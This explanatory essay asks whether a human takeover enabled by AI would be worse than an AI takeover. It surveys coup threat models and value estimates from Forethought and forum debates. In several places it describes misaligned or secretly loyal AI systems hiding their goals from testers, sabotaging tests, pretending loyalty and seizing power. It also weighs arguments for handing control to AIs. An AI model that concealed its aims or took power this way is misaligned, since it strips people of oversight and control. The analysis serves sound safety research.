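# Human takeover versus AI takeover: which would be worse for the long-run future?

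## What is being compared, and where did the question come from?

Advanced AI could leave a single agent, either an AI or a person, in control of the world. Most people who write about that danger assume the agent would be an AI pursuing aims nobody meant to give it. A few people have asked, mostly in essays, interviews and forum threads, which would be worse for the long-run future.

Suppose a company builds AI agents good enough to run its laboratories, and a government buys them to run its ministries, its power grid and most of its armed forces. The agents do good work for some years, but they also have aims that their developers neither intended nor noticed. Once the agents control enough of these systems, they stop accepting corrections, and the engineers, ministers and generals lose their access.

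In a human takeover, the company, the contracts and the machines can all be the same, but the agents carry out orders from the head of government or, equally, the head of the company. When a court rules against this leader, he ignores it. When crowds gather, he sends drones instead of conscripts, who might have doubts. The engineers lose their access here too, but this time because he ordered it.

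For most people the first weeks of the two stories could look much alike. The difference lies in whose aims steer everything afterwards.

### The terms

The comparison is between two scenarios. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against the wishes of the people who made and used them. In the kind of *human takeover* considered here, one person or a small group uses AI to help them gain decisive, unaccountable power over the world. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of power over one state in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. It may be a step towards human takeover, which requires power over the whole world.

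The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. "Actively" leaves out a slower story, in which AI makes the world so complicated that people can no longer understand or steer it. Bales also sets aside groups of people who use AI to disempower everyone else. Still, the paper's account of what disempowerment means is useful for both takeovers. It separates three conditions:

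- **Domination.** Someone holds illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves their interests, so they are not dominated.
- **Incapacitation.** You lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

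Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. For example, AI systems might leave people in comfortable possession of the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy for themselves. A human dictator dominates everyone and may incapacitate a great many people, but does not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a single human's whims still count as human influence. By definition, then, a human takeover guarantees only that some human decides. Whether this is worth anything depends on what that human decides. Bales does not assume that every loss of human control is bad, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing control.

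*Alignment*, in the plainest sense, means getting an AI to do what people want, but this definition doesn't specify which people. An *obedient AI* reliably does what its operator wants, whatever that is. A *value-aligned AI* acts on good values of its own and may refuse its operator. A *misaligned AI* has goals other than those its developers meant it to have. Developers also hope for *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for the system, though this leaves open who those people are.

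Success at alignment can prevent an AI takeover while making a human takeover easier. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised this point with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Filan observed that in the simplest version of a presidential coup, the technology that makes it possible "is just alignment", because the military robots do what the president says. A value-aligned robot would refuse, but if nobody can overrule its refusal, it matters a great deal that its values are right.

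*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nick Bostrom popularised the word in 2014, and *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* stresses that it covers novel-writing and persuasion as well as chess and calculus. A human takeover might not require superintelligence. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state with a loyal robot army could seize power without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy would be obvious.

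### Three questions that people run together

Human takeover and AI takeover can be compared on how likely each is, how bad each would be if it happened, and how much effort each deserves now. Someone can rank the two differently on different questions without contradiction, and Davidson appears to do so. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), the research note that started most of the current discussion, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. In the AXRP interview a few months later, he ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover, but added that coups come out ahead "on the margin" after accounting for neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on a problem.

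Human takeover can be the worse event, and the better one to work on, even if AI takeover is the bigger problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy 60% of the future's value, while human takeover has a 10% chance and would destroy 80%. Human takeover would do more damage if it happened, but AI takeover is the bigger problem because its expected loss (chance times damage) is 12% of the future's value, against 8% for human takeover. Because more people already work on AI takeover, an additional research team might cut its chance by only 0.1 percentage points, but might cut the chance of human takeover by 0.3 points. That would save 0.06% of the future's value in the first case and 0.24% in the second, so the team should work on human takeover, provided that its work doesn't change the risk of AI takeover.

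There are few actual estimates of the probability of takeover. The episode notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), another interview with Davidson, give AI-enabled coups an estimated 10% likelihood over the next 30 years. That figure is a guess about coups, which is different from the chance that someone gains control of the whole world. It also doesn't measure how bad the result would be, which is what most of the argument is about.

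### Mixed cases

The two opening stories are clear-cut because they are invented. Real cases could be harder to classify as human or AI takeover. A rough test is to ask whether the ruler or the AI would get its way if they wanted different things.

One route to takeover is through secret loyalties, where an engineer or executive trains AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve everyone. Davidson's view in the AXRP interview is that a tenth of the systems being secretly loyal might be enough, if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This would be a human takeover because the systems would be obeying a person who wanted it, even though to the generals it would look like machines turning on their owners.

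It is harder to classify a ruler who seized power with an AI's help, can no longer follow its reasoning, and signs what it drafts. This is a human takeover if the AI would still give way when he changed his mind. If it keeps him in office because a human face is useful in dealing with foreign governments, it is an AI takeover, even though he doesn't realize it. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which had happened, and the ruler might find out only when he and the AI first seriously disagreed. A human takeover can also become an AI takeover as the AI improves and the people who might have checked it lose their jobs.

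An AI takeover does not require an AI with bad values. Davidson's note allows that developers might give a system roughly the values they hoped for but fail to make it averse to seizing power to promote them. If that system seized power, it would still count as an AI takeover despite its decent intentions, because nobody asked for it. It would not be a takeover if voters knowingly appointed an AI to govern them for a fixed term and could remove it.

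Finally, a person might take over and then hand the universe to machines. The note points out that some people may not care about human extinction as such, and it cites the researcher Andrew Critch's word for views that lead to it, "successionism". If a successionist dictator did this, a human takeover would end with humanity disenfranchised.

### How the question arose

People first compared the two futures in detail by asking how much suffering each would cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, hosts *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a long essay by Brian Tomasik, one of the early writers on the subject. In the essay, parts of which date from 2014, Tomasik compares how much suffering a "rogue" AI and a "human-inspired" one would cause. He adds up what he calls made-up estimates, in arbitrary units,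 for sources of suffering such as the AI's own subprocesses and painful scientific experiments. The totals are about −210 for the rogue AI and −228 for the human-inspired one, which is a tie given what he describes as huge error bars.

Magnus Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that people have debated at some length whether a human-controlled future is better or worse for reducing suffering, without reaching a clear consensus. As an example, Vinding cites Tomasik, who puts the probability that human-controlled AI would mean less suffering than uncontrolled AI at 52%.

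Two features of this earlier debate limit what it can contribute here. It counted suffering and little else. And it compared uncontrolled AI with human control in general, which takes in a well-run democracy using obedient AI as well as a tyrant doing the same. Davidson's note, released on 11 January 2025 and revised on 20 May, narrowed the human side to someone who seizes power and widened the standard to the value of the future as a whole. Forethought labels it a rough research note and professes less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. In outline the argument runs:

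1. People fall far short of their own moral standards, and current AI systems come closer to meeting them.
2. Training explains the gap. Evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. (Future systems, trained more on completing tasks, may turn out less kind.)
3. The right comparison is between the humans and the AIs that *would seize power*, and both are probably worse than their average.
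4. An AI's seizing power is strong evidence that training for corrigibility failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI's values are bad.
5. A human's seizing power suggests "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and humans are likelier than AIs to act from sadism or revenge.
6. An AI able to take over would be very competent and would avoid catastrophic blunders that a human might make, although a human who followed AI advice could do as well.

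Based on these premises, Davidson leans towards AI takeover as the less bad outcome. Davidson does not say how much weight each premise should get, and several contain their own counterargument, so readers unsurprisingly reached different conclusions.

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, and commenters disagreed about how neglected the question had been. One thanked Davidson for addressing a "blind spot" and found it embarrassing how little thought the community had given to whether a typical future under human control would be good. Another, who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recalled that people there often discussed the comparison and that various people had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. This commenter thought readers were mistaking the title's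 "might be worse" for "will be worse in expectation", and concluded from the note's own arguments, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better.

That reading has some support in the text. Davidson illustrates premise 3 with a sketched graph in which an AI that seizes power uses the future worse, on average, than a human who does. He then gives reasons to distrust the graph, including premise 4, and the case for thinking AI takeover worse depends on how far one accepts them.

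Other commenters disputed the premises. One argued that AI systems routinely learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, since almost no competent human wants that. Someone replied that no human has ever held that much power, so nobody knows. A self-described long-time believer in AI risk was coming round to Davidson's side, and admitted muttering "Claude for President" (a reference to Anthropic's AI model) when frustrated with the government.

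Another exchange shows how easily the three questions can be confused. A user posting as evhub accepted the note's view if alignment turns out to be easy, but rejected it if alignment is hard. The reply was that difficulty obviously affects how likely an AI takeover is, but the note was about how bad one would be *given* that it happened. In response, evhub said that difficulty affects both, because the harder alignment is, the worse we should expect the values of any AI that takes over to be.

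The commenter who had mentioned a blind spot proposed that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world under human-controlled AI with the average world under AI control. Someone replied, as a small correction, that extra work on alignment changes the outcome only in close cases, so the comparison should be between worlds where developers barely solve the problem and worlds where they barely fail. An AI from a near miss is more likely to have kept some human values than an AI picked from all the possible failures.

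## How could a few people, and not an AI, end up in control?

Every ruler so far has depended on other people to fight, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, and a ruler who loses enough of them falls. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. That expectation matters because an officer won't attempt a coup if he thinks nobody will follow him.

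AI that could do these jobs would let a ruler manage without the people who do them now. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher and co-author of the report, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that labour is valuable but can't be seized. A government can lock workers up, but it can't use their labour without them. If AI can do everything of economic value, most people will have nothing left to withhold. Governments that live off oil often answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and Davidson and colleagues think revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. One wicked official can do only so much damage, but one AI system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out.

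All this assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the coups report came out. The report describes systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. It also predicts a great many of them. By one estimate, the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as a brain by then, the company could run between a million workers (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). The report leans towards the upper end, but even a million expert-level workers running around the clock would be more help than any conspirator has had.

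### Three ways to do without supporters

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

Heads of state and senior military officers are the most likely to get an AI workforce that obeys them alone. They could ask for it openly, because they have legitimate authority over the armed forces and a respectable reason to want AI that follows their orders. Engineers would also struggle to specify when the AI should refuse an order, such as whether a drone should obey a president or a court when the two disagree about what is lawful. Many people would rather not let weapons decide such questions, and the easy alternative is to build weapons that obey their commanders. A war or another emergency would leave less time to debate the issue and test the systems.

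AI could replace staff in civilian offices too. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff, and a leader with cheap AI labour could use those powers against his opponents. He could also replace the officials who run elections.

The chief executive of an AI company might gain military power through the models his company builds. He could order the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and so on until a secretly loyal model was running military hardware. With AI doing the research, no employee would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

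Davidson and colleagues concede that in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to discover, and took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. Detection may also improve as fast as concealment. But they worry that an auditor may have a weaker AI than the company's, or no access to the training data. The danger therefore depends a good deal on how far ahead the company is.

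Even without loyal systems inside the state, a small group would gain a lot from being the only people with the best AI. Rising costs could force most developers to stop competing, automated research could widen the leader's advantage, and a government could merge the remaining projects for security. Inside the leading project, managers might withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and then from most of the staff, while the chief executive or a senior official insisted on full access. The few people with access could use the AI for political strategy and propaganda, to hack into military systems, or to build up weapons quickly and in secret.

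These conditions reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to make models secretly loyal to him, and those models can give him good advice while performing badly for everyone else. He also wouldn't need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

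Someone could seize power this way without having planned to. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the head of a merged American AI project tells his AI workforce to make all future systems loyal to him because he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He seizes power only when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants much less than full control. They argue that leaders could have the opportunity for a coup, but they make no claim about how many would attempt one, so their argument can't be used to estimate how likely a coup is.

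### The steps it shares with an AI takeover

In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post announcing the report, Davidson argues that coups and AI takeover have very similar threat models. With some detail from the report, the two sequences run like this:

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build superhuman AI | Developers build superhuman AI |
| Control | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
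| Concealment | The AI hides its goals from testers | The AI hides its loyalty from testers, or its loyalty is open |
| Reach | Companies, ministries and armies come to rely on it | Companies, ministries and armies come to rely on it |
| Seizure | The AI takes power for itself | The AI takes power for the group |

An engineer who found a model sabotaging its tests might not know at first whether she had found a risk of AI takeover or of human takeover. The model could be protecting a goal that nobody gave it or one that her employer gave it.

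The important difference is that a misaligned AI would have to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, whereas a president can openly ask for an obedient army and may get funding for it. But a human needs the AI to remain obedient throughout. Davidson and colleagues note that someone might stage a coup without knowing that their AI was only pretending to be loyal. The coup might succeed, but only until the AI took power for itself.

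A commenter on the post thought a coup would make it easier for an AI to betray the plotter using it, because most people would oppose his agenda. He couldn't rely on them to monitor the AI, so he would have to trust it when it had the most to gain from betraying him.

### A slower route

Hadshar worries about coups, but she also expects messier changes to matter. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

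Besides power grabs, two things could put a few people in control, and one is wealth. A billionaire today can't easily turn money into work, since people have particular skills, dislike certain tasks and are hard to organise in large numbers. With AI, he can buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Their work earns him more money and influence, and he can use the money to run still more copies, so the cycle moves faster than it ever has with human workers.

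The other is epistemics, Hadshar's term for society's ability to understand what is happening to it. Events may move too fast to follow, or powerful people may spread confusion on purpose.

Whether this counts as a human takeover depends on how far it goes. At one end of Hadshar's range, a handful of people control every political decision that matters in the world. They have the decisive, unaccountable power that defines a takeover, even though they never used military force. At the other end, a fairly broad set of companies and governments has made elections unimportant. This is an oligarchy, which she considers a bad outcome even if everyone is comfortable, but its members still have to bargain with each other. The slow route may also be harder to resist than a coup, because there is no sudden event, such as soldiers appearing outside parliament, to alert people.

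Hadshar's prediction depends on AI getting much better. If AI stayed at its present level permanently, she said, she would expect companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

### From one country to the world

Davidson suggests in the LessWrong post that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. The leader could then try to stop other countries from developing powerful AI, or let his own country's economy outgrow theirs. Davidson and colleagues also mention new weapons that might shift the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, and the capture of solar energy in space.

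Whether a few people could use advanced AI to take control depends on how far ahead of their rivals they are. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a rival one year behind would lag by the equivalent of ten years today. A rival one month behind would lag by the equivalent of ten months, which is far too small a gap for the leader to conquer a major power. Even a rival one year behind might have nuclear weapons, and the leader would need some way to neutralise them.

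Readers of Davidson's post disagreed about this step. One thought a coup would end competition within the country but leave the international race as reckless as before. Someone replied that AI that can overthrow a government must already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon after the coup. A leader who had just overthrown his own government would be unlikely to hesitate to try. The person who replied accepted that this argument fails if the race is very close.

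Rival states are therefore a serious obstacle, and for anyone without a long lead they may be a decisive one. If they held out, the result would be a dictatorship in a divided world. That could be terrible for the people living in it, but it would leave other governments to oppose it, unless they signed treaties promising not to interfere. (How long such rule could last is a separate matter.)

An elected government with a commanding lead in AI could also come to dominate the rest of the world while its own constitution still worked. Another reader pointed out that everyone outside that country would then have no say over the AI that governed their lives. Anyone who later seized that government in a coup would also gain control of the rest of the world.

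### Would competitors and institutions stop it?

If several companies have equally good AI, none can easily overpower the others, and a government can use one company's systems to check another's. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single leading project would be much more dangerous. They still see a serious risk with several projects, partly because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. A head of state also has authority over every developer in the country, even when those developers compete.

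Two disputes in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give some evidence of who has leverage over the most advanced AI. Neither was a power grab. Officials used export controls, which Anthropic complied with, and purchasing rules, which it challenged in court.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent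 it. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration had shown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the leading developers' models were similarly capable at that skill, as people who trust in competition would hope.

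Competition did not protect either company from the government, though. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default".

Observers disputed the government's account of its actions. Officials call the framework voluntary, but the Center for American Progress titled its piece *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June order had less to do with the model than with the administration's feud with Anthropic. Whatever the motive, a letter from one department was enough to take two leading models away from their customers.

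A would-be autocrat needs AI models to work for him, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this is harder to achieve than cutting off access to them. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic had demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both issued these instructions on social media, and Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither cited any legal authority.

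In September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's decision (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority opinion relied partly on the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would do what it needed in a military operation.

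People worried about coups may see an AI that can refuse orders as a safeguard, but a general may worry that it gives a private company a say in how the army fights. The coups report supports both concerns, since it warns about leaders with perfectly obedient weapons and about companies with influence inside the military. Anthropic at least did not keep its restrictions secret, and the government's remedy was to stop buying from it. But a government with several good suppliers can look for the one that objects least, so competition may weaken this safeguard while strengthening others.

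The government did meet resistance in court. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked it from following through, and Mealey's later reported a ruling there that the designation violated free-speech rights (*Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). A D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

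When 80,000 Hours raised the checks-and-balances objection with Hadshar, she accepted that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated, but doubted that people would understand what was happening in time to coordinate against it. Courts are also slow. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's order and the appeals ruling. If technology were advancing at ten times its normal speed, almost six years' worth of change would happen in that time.

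Doubters can fairly reply that many potential plotters are opportunists, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, and that modest obstacles might deter them. It is encouraging that those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic include employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers and 149 former judges. But their successors could do the same only if AI laboratories, armies and courts still employ people.

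## By what standard could one takeover be worse than the other?

To say whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler after a successful takeover, we need a standard that applies to both. In Forethought's note on human takeover, Davidson asks how well each would use the "cosmic endowment", meaning all the matter and energy that civilisation could ever reach. Several others who have compared human and AI control similarly estimate what share of the future's possible value each kind of ruler would achieve.

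### From extinction to the best future

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives the fullest account of this scale. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wrote part of the series with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. The series sets the value of near-term extinction at 0% and that of the best feasible future at 100%, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It values every other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two. For example, a future is worth 50% if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 50–50 chance of the best feasible future or near-term extinction. The series calls any future worth at least 50% a *mostly-great future*.

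The gambles measure only value, so someone could agree that a gamble was the better prospect and still think it wrong to stake other people's lives on it. Anyone who thinks some futures can't be compared will have trouble using the scale.

Some futures would be worse than extinction, and the same method gives them negative values. If extinction would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and a hellish one, the hellish one is worth −100%.

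Either takeover could lead to many different futures, so its value is an average over them, weighted by probability:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here each *p* is the chance of an outcome and each *v* is its value.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a human takeover has a 30% chance of leading to a good future, worth half as much as the best possible one, and a 2% chance of leading to a hellish one. An AI takeover has a 15% chance of leading to the same good future and a 0.5% chance of leading to a hellish one. In either case, the universe otherwise stays empty, which is worth nothing. The hellish future contains as much suffering as the best future contains happiness.

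The good futures contribute 15% to the value of the human takeover (0.30 × 50%) and 7.5% to that of the AI takeover. How much to subtract for the hellish ones depends on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness:

| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | −5% | 2.5% |

If suffering and good count equally, the human takeover is clearly better. If suffering counts ten times as much as good, the human takeover is worse than extinction, even though the chance of hell is only one in fifty. The ranking flips at a weight of 5 because the human takeover has 7.5 points more expected good and 1.5 points more expected suffering, and 7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 5.

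In draft work, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering should weigh roughly 4 to 10 times as much as goods. Two people could agree on every probability in the example, both choose a weight from that range, and still rank the takeovers differently. The probabilities matter just as much. If the chance of a human-made hell were 1% instead of 2%, the weight would have to reach 15 to flip the ranking.

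### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *flourishing* is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. If surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, figures close to MacAskill's own views, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while raising flourishing to 100% would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

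MacAskill puts the two takeovers on different sides of this division. He groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction, as a future worth roughly nothing, but lists human concentration of power among the obstacles to flourishing. If an AI takeover is worth nothing, a human takeover can be worse only if it is worse than extinction, so the classification alone would settle most cases. But an AI takeover that preserved a fifth of the future's value would not be a near-total loss, so it would count as surviving by MacAskill's definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow, in a footnote, that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future. Comparing the takeovers therefore requires an estimate of the future's value under each, however they are classified.

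Flourishing is so low in these figures because MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and at peace. Even this might fall far short of the best. It might stay on a few planets, when a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more. Its people might own digital minds that deserved rights, or they might be mistaken about what makes a life go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of value as the product of many such factors. A society that scored 80% on each of five factors would achieve only 33% of the possible value (0.8⁵).

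If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a kindly dictator who gives everyone on Earth a long and happy life but leaves the rest of the galaxy unused scores close to zero. So does an AI that kills everyone and fills the galaxy with worthless machinery. Whether everyone on Earth lives or dies barely affects the score. A ruler's expected score then depends mostly on its chance of getting nearly everything right, even if that chance is small.

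Moorhouse acknowledged the problem in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, saying that measuring futures against the best one has a "missing mood". It makes a future with a tiny fraction of that value sound barren, even though the joy in it would be real and could far exceed all the good so far. Moorhouse also described people who are easier to please, who want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. The kindly dictator does very well by their standard, and so would an AI that left people the Earth and did nothing terrible elsewhere.

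MacAskill gives his current estimate of flourishing in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay he wrote with Moorhouse. He puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it might be. His estimate was once below 1%, but arguments that people might come to agree on good values, or strike bargains that gave each group most of what it wanted, moved him close to 10%. He settled on the current range after examining those arguments in more depth.

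That is one philosopher's guess, and it averages over every future in which humanity survives, including the democratic ones. There is reason to expect a human takeover to do worse than the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse place most of their hope in bargaining between groups with different values, and a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone whose values are right. (A dictator might still come round to good values alone, which is a separate question.)

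### What share would an AI achieve?

The best-known figures for AI control come from an exchange on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Matthew Barnett (2023), who disagrees with much of the case for AI risk, asked for a good statement of it so that he could reply. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%.

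Barnett thought it bizarre to rate aliens above AIs, which learn from human data and whose makers will try hard to align them. When the discussion turned to exact numbers, he offered his own:

- aligned AI, built immediately: 100%
- aligned AI, built in 100 years: 50%
- unaligned AI, built in 100 years: 25%
- unaligned AI, built immediately: 15%

Barnett and Greenblatt were measuring different things, although Barnett's 15% falls inside Greenblatt's range and Greenblatt wondered whether they had only minor quantitative disagreements. Barnett said he values the people who now exist, with their relationships and communities, more than he values humanity as a species. Much of what he values will be gone in a century, so in his ranking even aligned AI is worth half as much if it arrives late. Greenblatt cares mainly about how the resources of the far future get used, whoever uses them.

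Barnett and Greenblatt were both guessing. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question, and he thought the people whose judgement he might trust had spent less than three working years on it in total.

Neither man gave a figure for human takeover. Greenblatt's confidence in human control rested on something like today's Western institutions and AI companies, whose decisions he trusted more than he would trust an AI's motives. If, as he estimated, an AI that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, a human takeover is worse only if the dictator would achieve less than that. Someone who expects a typical dictator to be half as good as ordinary human control should therefore prefer the dictator, while someone who expects a twentieth should prefer the AI.

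Later writing has done little to narrow this down. In 2025 Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably make the future much less good. This is consistent with the direction of his earlier estimate, but he didn't attach a number to it.

A newer set of guesses makes human rule look worse. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines three futures. In an optimal world, someone has found the right values and acts on them. In a compromise world, decisions follow a bargain between reasonable moral theories. An unguided world is more like the present one, and the blogger expects it if humans keep control. The blogger guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than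 10% of the value of the compromise world. Together, these guesses put the value of human control below 1% of the optimum, well under MacAskill's 5–10%.

An AI could easily do better than human control at that level. But Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand power to AIs only after long testing has shown them to be aligned, wise and open to moral argument. An AI that seized power would have skipped that testing, so the essay's optimism about AI rule doesn't apply to it.

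### Would an AI's own flourishing count?

During the exchange, Greenblatt pointed Barnett to an earlier essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about when an unaligned AI would still do something worthwhile with the universe. Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is valued at zero, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI.

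Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's goals are worth achieving from the question of whether it can suffer or enjoy things. An AI might deserve kind treatment and still have goals that nobody else has any reason to want achieved. He thinks an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit, is as accurate a picture of AIs as the more common one of children who will grow up and make strange art among the stars. Companies may also learn to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, which would make anyone who doubted that AIs should inherit the universe look like a monster.

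The same distinction applies to a human ruler. A dictator certainly has feelings, but one man's happiness is negligible on this scale. It matters far more whether the things he wants done with the galaxies are worth doing.

Christiano does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he argues for this with a thought experiment that he admits is insane as a plan. In it, we simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation a little less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody would have designed them to share our aims, but they would have come about much as we did, and it is hard to say why their use of the universe should be worth less than ours. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To avoid handing over to nasty successors,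 each civilisation could test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others.

So at least one kind of unaligned AI passes, and Christiano suspects that many more do, though he doesn't know how broad the category is. He tentatively guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

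Even so, Christiano would much rather build aligned AI, because it leaves time to think before anyone makes an irreversible choice. That argument depends on nearly everyone taking part in the thinking. In a human takeover, even if the AI is perfectly obedient, it preserves those choices only for its operator. If he has no interest in thinking further, alignment doesn't give the rest of the world any time to think.

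### Is it bias to prefer a human ruler?

Barnett suspected that estimates like Greenblatt's came from a bias towards evolved or biological beings, which would explain why someone could be fairly content with aliens, or even with dogs bred to human intelligence, but not with AIs. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) takes the argument further and suggests that many people have in mind the stereotype of a "paperclip maximiser" that turns everything into paperclips. Greenblatt replied that the essay missed the key considerations for someone who wants as much value as possible across the whole future.

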